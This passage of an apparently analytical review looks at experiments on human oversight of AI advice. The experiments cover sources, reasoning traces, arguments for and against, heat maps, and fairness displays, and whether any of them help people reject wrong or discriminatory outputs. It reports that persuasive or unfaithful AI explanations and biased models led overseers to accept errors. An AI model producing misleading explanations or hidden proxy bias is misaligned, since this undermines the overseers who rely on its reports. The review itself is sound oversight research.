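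People who saw sources, by contrast, accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and their sensitivity (d′) was about half a unit higher. The effect of sources depended on whether the answer was right (p = 0.002 in the paper's own test). Still, a d′ of 0.15 is only slightly better than guessing, and people with sources accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

One likely reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source got the question right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but opened none. Careful people may be more likely to click, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the sources. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which an overseer can't assume of links from a chatbot.

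Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, a share of about half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3 per cent of those with a consistent one.

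So people can use a written explanation to catch an error if the text is visibly flawed, though most missed or excused even a flaw in simple arithmetic. The contradictions occurred by chance in the explanations for only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the study can't show whether contradictions would also have made people doubt right answers.

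### Evidence on the same screen

If few people follow a link, making the evidence easier to reach might help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put it one click away in the same window. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty, based on two documents that participants could open. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

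One group read an explanation of the verdict. A second read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with each other or the claim. The third saw only the verdict and the percentage.

| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | 0.22 |
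| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 0.05 |

Sensitivity was almost identical in the three groups. The criterion shifted as expected, with participants accepting slightly more often after a defence of the verdict and slightly less often after an account of the uncertainty, but the researchers found no significant effect of the explanations on acceptance. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." If others did too, they did not do so often enough to affect the averages.

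All three groups did far better than the participants who worked with Theta, and Warren and colleagues credit the documents. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and people named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else on the screen. This is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the study did not directly test their effect. The claims also differed from Theta's questions, and a cautious participant could choose "do more research" without finding anything wrong with the verdict, which made rejection easier than in most experiments.

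People did read less when they had an explanation. Without one, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the other two groups. Since sensitivity did not fall, the explanations may have worked as summaries that saved some reading. That would help an overseer with a long queue, provided the summaries were as good as those in the study, which the researchers had checked and lightly edited.

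In pilot testing, the researchers first asked people to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. People concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question and limited them to five minutes per claim. This suggests that an overseer who has time to read the evidence may not need the explanation, or even the AI.

### Advice split into parts

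Software can also show an overseer the partial judgements behind an overall verdict. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. A language model gave advice based on two types of input, or modalities, which were photographs and a list of specifications. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Half of each group read written explanations too.

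Three car experts had decided the right answer for each listing. The model agreed with them on 75 per cent of the listings.

| | Correct decisions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| With separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| With explanation | 63.9% | 71.9% | 60.0% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
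| With both | 66.9% | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions, which the paper calls appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points for those who also saw the separate verdicts. The combined gain was significant on the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025).

The term "appropriate reliance" overstates this result. The differences in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, while the criterion rose with each addition to the screen. People mostly accepted more advice, and they scored higher because three-quarters of it was right. Mishra and colleagues draw the same conclusion. A participant who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have been right 75 per cent of the time, about eight percentage points above the best group. If the model had been less accurate than its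 users, the same shift would have lowered their scores.

Showing people the model's two partial verdicts was clearly harmful when the verdicts agreed. It raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, but raised acceptance of wrong advice even more, from 62.5 to 75.0 per cent. People seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation. But the researchers had chosen the listings so that the model was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. The same model had also produced both verdicts, so they could easily share a mistake.

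When the two verdicts conflicted, participants rejected about 46 per cent of the wrong advice whether or not they saw the verdicts. Nothing on the screen indicated what a conflict meant, and in this experiment errors were no more likely when the verdicts conflicted. In a real system they might be, but people would need to know how often a conflict accompanies an error before they could use it. The experiment also included only eight wrong listings of each type, so some of the results may depend on particular cars.

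### Reasoning traces

Many recent language models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace looks like a record of how the model found its answer, but it may be inaccurate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how traces affect people who can't check the answer in any other way.

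The participants judged answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They had finished high school and knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but seldom enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

The study had five conditions with 25 people in each. One group saw only the answer. Three other groups also saw, respectively, the full trace, a summary of it, and a justification of the answer that a second model had written afterwards. The last group saw arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

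| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 45.8% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 42.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 53.1% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

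Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the arguments for and against made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. Sensitivity was higher in all four groups that saw an explanation than in the group that saw only the answer, and highest in the group that saw a trace. People who saw a trace accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer, but many more right ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 47.3 per cent with the answer alone and between 40.9 and 43.9 per cent in the other four groups.

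The study is too small to rank the explanations, or even to show that any of them helped. Each group judged about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. If these judgements are all independent, the difference in d′ between two groups has a margin of error of about ±0.5, which is larger than the biggest gain over seeing the answer alone (about 0.4). The criterion values do fit the pattern of the other experiments, because people accepted more answers overall when they saw a one-sided justification or a trace.

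Ratings were again a poor guide to usefulness. Participants rated 83 per cent of the justifications as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterwards. They rated only 56.5 per cent of the actual traces as helpful. Participants accepted 87 per cent of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they did not, but their judgements were correct more often in the second case (67 per cent, against 56 per cent). Wrong answers were more common among the traces they found unhelpful, so difficulty in following a trace may have been a useful clue that the answer was wrong.

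In a 2026 experiment that used language models as overseers, detailed traces made the models reject more correct work, but the models did not miss more errors. This experiment did not test people. In the exam experiment, people rejected fewer right answers when they saw a trace.

### Arguments for and against an output

Almost all of these explanations support the AI's output. An overseer who suspects an error has to find the opposing arguments herself, and the experiments suggest that she often doesn't. Miller has proposed a different design, evaluative AI, in which the software presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the decision to the person.

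The last condition in the exam experiment is a simple version of this idea, although participants still saw the AI's answer. They rejected 53.1 per cent of the wrong answers, more than any other group, and their criterion was almost the same as that of people who saw only the answer. The arguments seemed most useful to people who thought they could solve the problem with more time. In this group, 64.0 per cent of judgements were correct, compared with 47.4 per cent among similar people who saw only the answer. Among people who said they already knew the solution, those who saw the arguments did worse, with 61.5 per cent correct against 80.0 per cent, though this comparison probably rests on few judgements. The opposing arguments may have confused some people who had been right to begin with.

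*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test with 450 people. The task was based on the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and give reasons. Participants looked through a simulated feed of twelve posts, two of which were illegal under German criminal law, and had to choose the legal provision that applied. The illegal posts involved banned symbols, incitement, hate speech or drug sales.

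One group had no help. A second had a conventional assistant, which highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it. A third could read arguments for and against several provisions, none of which the software had selected. In the two groups with AI, the assistance was correct for one of the illegal posts and contained an error for the other. The researchers used three types of error:

- a near miss, where the provision was wrong but close in meaning, such as incitement instead of hate speech
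- an overbroad provision, which was related to the post but covered too much
- an irrelevant provision

When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than people who saw a single suggestion. Their wrong choices were also legally closer to the right provision. These advantages appeared particularly when the AI suggested a near miss or an overbroad provision, and less when it suggested an irrelevant one. Perhaps people can dismiss a plainly irrelevant suggestion without a counterargument. The conventional assistant did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, and sometimes its users wrote worse reasons than people without AI.

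When the AI was right, the arguments had no such advantage, and the single suggestion let people decide faster. How useful the arguments are therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the experiment it got half of the illegal posts wrong, but an overseer whose system is wrong once in fifty cases would read the opposing arguments fifty times to benefit once. Sekwenz and colleagues also measured the gain in accuracy against people who had received a wrong suggestion, a group that is fairly easy to outperform. A platform would also want to know whether the opposing arguments are better than no AI at all.

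Another limit of arguments about a case is that an overseer cannot learn from them how the model decides. A language model could easily list the refused loan applicant's high income as a reason for the loan and her high debt as a reason against it. Both points would be sensible and might help the loan officer make a better decision, but the officer would have no reason to suspect that the bank's model had used the applicant's postcode.

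## Experiments on catching unfair treatment

A single refused loan seldom shows discrimination, because the refusal usually looks unfair only when compared with decisions on other people's applications. The trait behind the decision may also be hidden. Like postcode in the loan model, attendance at a women's college can be a proxy feature, which lets a model disadvantage women without receiving their gender.

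Unfair treatment is harder to detect in a small number of decisions. Suppose a system approves two of five women and three of five men. If it had decided each application by coin toss, it would still have approved more men than women 38 per cent of the time. An overseer would have to compare about 100 women with 100 men to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 40 and 60 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

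### Professionals with a discriminatory model

The largest experiment on this problem comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had done well.

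Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group worked alone, another received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Both groups with AI also saw explanations, which used LIME to grade every characteristic of an applicant with plus and minus signs. For example, "female" might appear with two minuses beside it. The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

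Users of the generic model followed its advice as readily as users of the fair one, though neither group followed it closely. Even when the overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, people chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The advice still changed the outcome. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic model also led people to discriminate against Italians, while the fair one did not remove their bias about nationality.

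This is stronger evidence against relying on a warned individual than against explanations. Nobody used the generic model without seeing the grades, so the study can't show whether people would have done worse without them. Most participants also had a financial incentive not to override the AI, because they would have earned more by following either model every time. An officer who sees that gender counts against an applicant, but expects a reward for following the model, has little reason to reject its advice. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

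Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues explain in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the full report on the study, how a fair model could in theory make a biased person's decisions worse. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and a manager hires the man unless the woman is at least two points better. With a fair and accurate model, the manager sees the true scores and hires the man. Without it, the manager might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The model would then help the manager discriminate more consistently. The researchers found no sign of this in their data. People's own preferences affected their choices about equally with either model or with none.

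### Gender and women's colleges

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) included people who used a biased model without explanations. Its 350 online participants predicted whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. The borrowers' details came from a real lending website, but the researchers gave each borrower an invented gender and made late payment more common among women. Some participants worked with a model that used gender directly, and the rest with one that used the borrower's university, which could be a women's college.

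The explanation was a bar chart showing how much each feature counted towards a prediction of "complete" or "late". Participants judged ten borrowers in each of two rounds. The model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time, the same proportions as in the coin-toss example.

Between the rounds, the researchers told everyone that the model failed the four-fifths rule, a US benchmark under which the disadvantaged group's approval rate should be at least 80 per cent of the other group's. They also told some of the people whose model used universities how strongly each one was associated with women or men. The table lists the statistically significant effects. The first row compares people with and without explanations, and the other rows compare the same people before and after a disclosure.

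| | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | More people notice unfairness, but they approve fewer women | No change in noticing, and people approve fewer women |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | No change | No change |
| Bias and colleges disclosed, no explanations | Not applicable | More people notice unfairness |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | People approve more women | People rate the model as less fair and approve more women |
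| Bias and colleges disclosed, with explanations | Not applicable | More people notice unfairness, and they approve more women |

Explanations helped people see the bias when the chart named gender, but not when it named a university. In both cases, the explanations made people's decisions less equal. Some participants seem to have mistaken the model's bias for knowledge about colleges. Without explanations, people judged colleges by their own impressions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With explanations, one participant wrote that a borrower from a women's college "didn't go to a good college."

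Explanations alone also raised accuracy, but agreeing with the model's bias could count as being accurate. The researchers had built the link between gender and late payment into the data and took it into account when they estimated the right answers.

The warning made decisions significantly fairer only among people who also had explanations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the others knew about the bias but lacked the information to overturn individual predictions. But the improvement mainly undid the harm the explanations had caused. People with both explanations and disclosures recognised the bias more often than people with neither, but their decisions weren't significantly fairer. Everyone received the warning before the second round, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Practice probably doesn't explain all of it, since people without explanations had the same practice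 and did not become significantly fairer.

The comments show that a proxy feature is an obstacle because an overseer has to notice it and also know what it stands for. One participant thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to find discrimination in the charts. Others had seen the list of colleges but couldn't remember which ones admitted men.

A women's college is also fairly easy to recognize as a proxy for gender. The researchers made university the only feature on the screen with a strong link to gender. If a bank's model combined a dozen features that were each weakly linked to gender, no single bar would look suspicious, and a list of proxies would be too long to remember.

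### Highlighted words in biographies

People may also judge a model by whether its explanation includes a sensitive trait, even if that is a poor guide to the model's errors. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl tested this in *On Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants read 14 short biographies of professors and teachers and decided which occupation each person had, with a recommendation from an AI.

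The researchers trained two models that gave the same recommendations for these biographies, but one relied on gendered words such as pronouns and the other on words related to the job. LIME highlighted the words that mattered most. A third group saw the recommendations without highlights. Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six followed the stereotype, either labeling a woman who was a professor as a teacher or a man who was a teacher as a professor.

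Participants were about equally accurate in all three groups, and neither kind of highlight helped them tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The highlights did change which recommendations they overrode. When they saw gendered words highlighted, they more often went against the stereotype, for instance by deciding that a woman was a professor. They did this whether the recommendation was right or wrong. When they saw job-related words highlighted, they more often went along with the stereotype.

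As a result, the difference in error rates between women and men narrowed with gendered words and widened with job-related ones. The difference can narrow even if participants' judgement doesn't improve, for example if a participant overrides, at random, half of the recommendations that call a woman a teacher and half of those that call a man a professor.

| Share misclassified | If she follows every recommendation | If she overrides half at random |
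|---|---|---|
| Women who are professors | 75% | 37.5% |
| Men who are professors | 0% | 50% |
| Women who are teachers | 0% | 50% |
| Men who are teachers | 75% | 37.5% |
| Total errors (of 14) | 6 | 6 on average |

Among professors, the gap between women and men shrinks from 75 points to 12.5, but she makes as many errors as before. Half of her errors have shifted from women professors and men teachers to women teachers and men professors. In signal detection terms, she has lowered her response criterion for recommendations that fit the stereotype, but her sensitivity to errors is still zero.

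This may be worthwhile if the original errors did more harm. A recruiter who mistakes a woman professor for a teacher may never show her a suitable job. But the improvement depends on which words are highlighted. Schoeffer and colleagues trace this to "fairness through unawareness", the belief that a model is fair if it doesn't use sensitive features. Participants rated the model that used gendered words as less fair, and people who gave low ratings overrode more recommendations, but their overrides were no more accurate.

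The belief is unreliable in both directions. Earlier research on the same collection of biographies found that a model can discriminate without using pronouns, and in some real cases using a sensitive feature has helped a disadvantaged group. The two models in the experiment made identical errors on these biographies, so participants had no reason to trust one more than the other on this task. An organisation could make a biased model look fair by removing the gendered words without correcting the errors.

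### What people carry over

A biased system may influence people even after they stop using it. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) had people make 60 hiring decisions, 20 alone, 20 with an AI's advice and 20 alone again. Each time, they chose between two candidates after seeing their photographs and their scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. When a man and a woman competed in the middle phase, the AI always recommended the man for half the groups and the woman for the other half.

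Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, for instance that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been better. The explanations never mentioned gender. They were also untrue for these pairs, because gender alone decided the recommendation. The software picked a feature on which the rejected candidate had scored lower.

Only 8 of the 294 participants in the main analysis reported any systematic bias. This figure may be too low, because the researchers asked an optional, very general question about whether people had noticed anything about the tool. When the candidates had similar qualifications, participants followed about 70 per cent of the recommendations, and the explanations did not significantly change this rate.

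The difference appeared in the last 20 decisions, when people who had received advice without explanations shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured and people who had read the counterfactuals shifted towards the other. This analysis used only pairs of candidates with equal total scores, so it included just 130 participants, but the opposite shifts are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

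Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance, perhaps because people sensed the bias without being able to name it. A more mundane possibility is that the counterfactuals always described how the rejected candidate could have won, so participants spent the middle phase reading about merits that candidates of the disfavoured gender almost had. Either way, the result is not encouraging for oversight, because people who overcompensate for a bias they haven't identified may treat the next group of candidates unfairly in the opposite direction.

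The reversal may not generalize either. According to Goyal and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues found that explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, even after they lost access to the model and its explanations.

### Showing the bias directly

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct approach in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. The AI's recommendation on each case came with an explanation showing how much and in which direction the AI was biased between ethnic groups overall, and how much each feature contributed to that bias.

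The 48 participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose details came from American criminal records. The researchers had rearranged the records so that criminal history and later reoffending were unrelated to sex or ethnicity. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's advice, and some with both the advice and the bias display.

Participants treated the groups most evenly when they had both advice and the display. Their accuracy differed between ethnic groups by 26.6 percentage points when they decided alone, 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with advice and the display. The differences between the sexes fell similarly, although the display showed only ethnic bias. Overall accuracy stayed close to 60 per cent.

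However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the display, and this may account for the entire trend. The researchers measured each gap as an absolute difference, so chance errors in opposite directions do not cancel out. One extra mistake moves the gap by 25 points when there are four candidates from each ethnic group, but by only about 6 points when there are 16. The last row of the table gives the average gap expected from unbiased people who are right 60 per cent of the time.

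| | Alone (8 decisions) | With advice (16) | With advice and display (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gap between ethnic groups | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Expected gap without any bias | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues write that a simulation they ran before the study found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. They also call the gain over advice alone marginal in one place and significant in another, without directly testing whether the fairness gaps differed between those two conditions.

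Participants' decisions to deny parole also became more accurate. With the display, 62.8 per cent of the people they denied had gone on to reoffend, compared with 53.5 per cent with advice alone and 45.3 per cent without AI. But because half the candidates in every condition had reoffended, a group that is right 60 per cent of the time must deny parole to more reoffenders than non-reoffenders, so its combined figure can't be below 50 per cent. The 45.3 per cent probably comes from averaging the percentages of participants who had each denied parole to only a few people. If so, some of this gain may be an artefact too.

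Even a real gain would be hard to interpret. The researchers simulated the recommendations so that half were right, and they generated the bias displays at random. Participants therefore couldn't learn from the display which advice to reject. At most, it could have reminded them to treat people equally. Daish and colleagues argue that they ruled out a reminder effect by varying the order of the conditions, but a reminder shown on every screen of one condition could work there regardless of order. The display also made the software significantly harder to use and did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI.

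### Measures for groups, explanations for cases

If discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, an overseer needs a measure computed over many decisions to detect it, since ten decisions provide almost no information about a difference in approval rates. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Commission's study, likewise calls for continuous monitoring of the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

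The experiments give less support to the idea that such a measure helps people judge individual cases. When Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths rule, those without explanations decided much as before. The warning to professionals in the Commission's study didn't prevent discrimination either. An officer who knows that a model approves too few women still doesn't know which refusals to reverse. If she reverses some at random, the approval rates may become equal without any decision becoming more sensible, as with the biographies.

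A person responsible for systemic oversight could instead use the measure to decide whether to withdraw or retrain the model. None of these experiments gave participants that power, so the case for group-level measures rests more on statistics than on tests with people. Such a person would also need to know who belongs to which group. The lending records that Goyal and colleagues used didn't include gender, because US law bars lenders from considering it, so the researchers had to invent it.

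Explanations of single cases are most useful where a model relies directly on a protected feature. One correct counterfactual that changes only the applicant's gender is then enough to prove this, without first collecting 200 applications. Participants in the study by Goyal and colleagues noticed unfairness more often when the chart named gender, and several wrote that they had tried to ignore it. Kuhl and Bush's counterfactuals hid the role of gender, so they are not evidence against this use.

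Case-level explanations can also help locate a fault that a group measure has detected. A gap in approval rates doesn't show its cause, but explanations for a sample of refused women might show that attending certain colleges keeps lowering their scores. An analyst could then check how strongly those colleges are associated with gender. Comparing similar cases may also help. Goyal and colleagues cite work by Dodge and colleagues in which explanations of individual outcomes, such as those showing how similar people were treated, made unequal treatment easier to see. In Goyal and colleagues' own study, a participant who had no explanations overrode a prediction that a woman would pay late, after remembering that the model had predicted on-time repayment for a man with the same occupation.

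## Professionals at work: trials and studies of practice

Most participants in the error-catching experiments were online volunteers with a few minutes' practice. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans, or a caseworker who has to answer for what happens to a family, might get more out of an explanation. They might also have less time for it, or more confidence in their own judgement. A few trials have given professionals the same AI with and without explanations, which the experiment with hiring and lending professionals did not do, but the results of the best-known trials conflict.

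### Factory inspectors and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest success. In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland had 35 minutes to inspect pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Each worker saw a picture of a faultless board for reference and an AI's quality score, from 0 to 100, for each board. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map marking where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

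The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards a worker rejected and the share of faultless boards the worker approved. It was 88.6 per cent with the score alone and 96.3 per cent with the heat map. Workers with the heat map found 93.0 per cent of the defects, against 82.0 per cent for the others, and took no longer per board (about five seconds).

In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one. Balanced accuracy was 79.1 per cent in the group without a heat map and 83.8 per cent in the group with one (p = 0.01). Both groups found 90.4 per cent of the lesions, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that radiologists reported a lesion in about 32 per cent of the healthy X-rays without the heat map and 23 per cent with it.

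The table shows how people in both experiments responded to the AI's right and wrong outputs. The rates come from the paper, and d′ and c are calculated from them.

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 2.61 | 0.21 |
| Factory workers, heat map | 98.6% | 96.9% | 4.06 | 0.17 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 0.79 | 0.20 |
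| Radiologists, heat map | 82.1% | 50.8% | 0.94 | 0.45 |

With the heat map, the factory workers accepted more right outputs and rejected more wrong ones, so their sensitivity rose a great deal while their criterion hardly moved. The radiologists mainly became more willing to accept the AI's output, including when it was wrong. Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for the drop in how often the radiologists rejected wrong outputs, and it may be due to chance. Going by its stated accuracy, the AI misjudged only five of the 50 X-rays, so the drop amounts to about one fewer error caught for every three radiologists. The AI also misjudged only five of the 200 boards, so the workers' improvement amounts to about one more error caught for every two workers.

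A worker who sees a coloured patch on a circuit board can compare that spot with the reference picture and see that a component is missing, without knowing anything about the model. Expertise seems to have mattered little, because when Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with non-experts recruited online, the heat map raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 points among the inspectors. A radiologist, however, has no picture of the same patient's lungs without a lesion to compare with the highlighted spot, and lesions are often small.

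The researchers stress that the heat map predicts defects no better than the score does. But it also shows workers where a defect might be, which they can't tell from a score of 40 out of 100. The heat map may therefore have helped them by giving more detailed advice, whether or not they learned how the model works. Defects and lesions were also more common in the experiments than at work, so the participants may have searched harder than they normally would.

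### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a model is systematically wrong, unlike the factory's AI, which was nearly always right. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

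Participants first judged two patients without AI, and their diagnoses were 73.0 per cent accurate. They then judged six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the participants also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray. The table gives the change in accuracy from the starting level, in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
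|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, people who saw explanations lost 2.3 points less than those who did not (the table's figures give 2.2 because of rounding). The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore can't rule out a useful benefit, but even at the upper end of that range, more than a third of the loss would have remained.

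According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlighted areas on the clinicians' screens showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who notices this has a reason to distrust the prediction, but she still has to set aside a number she has already read and work out from scratch whether the patient has pneumonia. By contrast, a factory worker who follows the heat map can see whether the board has a defect.

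Smaller studies of doctors also give little sign that heat maps help much beyond the prediction itself. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with saliency heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the predictions and to 88.5 per cent with the maps, but the gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

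Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions alone did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The same tendency may explain why heat maps helped in the X-ray experiment by Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists who saw only the AI's score rejected more than a quarter of its correct outputs, and those who also saw heat maps did better by accepting more of them. If the model were biased, accepting more of its outputs would do harm.

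### Written reasons for rejecting an idea

Many professional judgements do not involve finding a defect or lesion. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 real entries to a health competition should go on to the next round. One condition had no AI, a second showed GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and a third added GPT-4's written reasons.

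Evaluators were more likely to follow the recommendation when it came with reasons, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. The paper reports a 19 per cent increase in agreement with the AI, which it attributes to having AI at all and not to the reasons alone. In an earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw its reasons. On objective criteria, where evaluators could look up the facts in the application, the reasons made no significant difference.

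The 72 evaluators whom the study classed as experts responded much like the 156 community volunteers. "Expert" is a loose term here, covering anyone who worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. Still, they were doing a real task for an organisation they knew, and a persuasive paragraph swayed them despite that familiarity.

The extra agreement was harmful when the recommendation was wrong. A newer version of the paper, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, uses the term "productive override" for cases where an evaluator recognises a flawed recommendation and rejects it. The written reasons led to fewer productive overrides and to substantially more rejections of entries that an independent expert panel wanted to keep. The researchers attribute this to evaluators reading the persuasive text instead of checking the application themselves.

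Some evaluators did use the reasons critically. Mouse tracking showed that evaluators who clicked more when GPT-4 rejected an entry on objective grounds were also more likely to override it, especially if they had the written reasons. But they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

The versions of the study also differ on which AI conditions did better than people working alone. The 2025 conference paper reports that both did, while the newer version reports an improvement only for bare recommendations. In both versions, "better" means closer to a panel's judgement, and nobody knows which of the rejected ideas would have succeeded.

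Written reasons had a similar effect on trained tutors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4's advice was right in 16 of every 20 cases. Participants saw this advice alone, with a written reason, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both.

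| | Wrong advice followed by tutors | Wrong advice followed by online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Written reason | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Highlighted words | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Both | 71.8% | 83.9% |

Across both groups, written reasons significantly increased the share of wrong advice that people followed (p = 0.004), while highlighting did not. Neither significantly affected accuracy. For the tutors, the published averages imply that written reasons raised acceptance of right advice from about 79 to 85 per cent. Their d′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, was 0.4 without reasons and 0.3 with them. Their c, which measures their overall tendency to accept advice, rose from 0.6 to 0.8, so the reasons mostly made them accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong. The tutors also took about ten seconds per case with an explanation and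 six with the advice alone.

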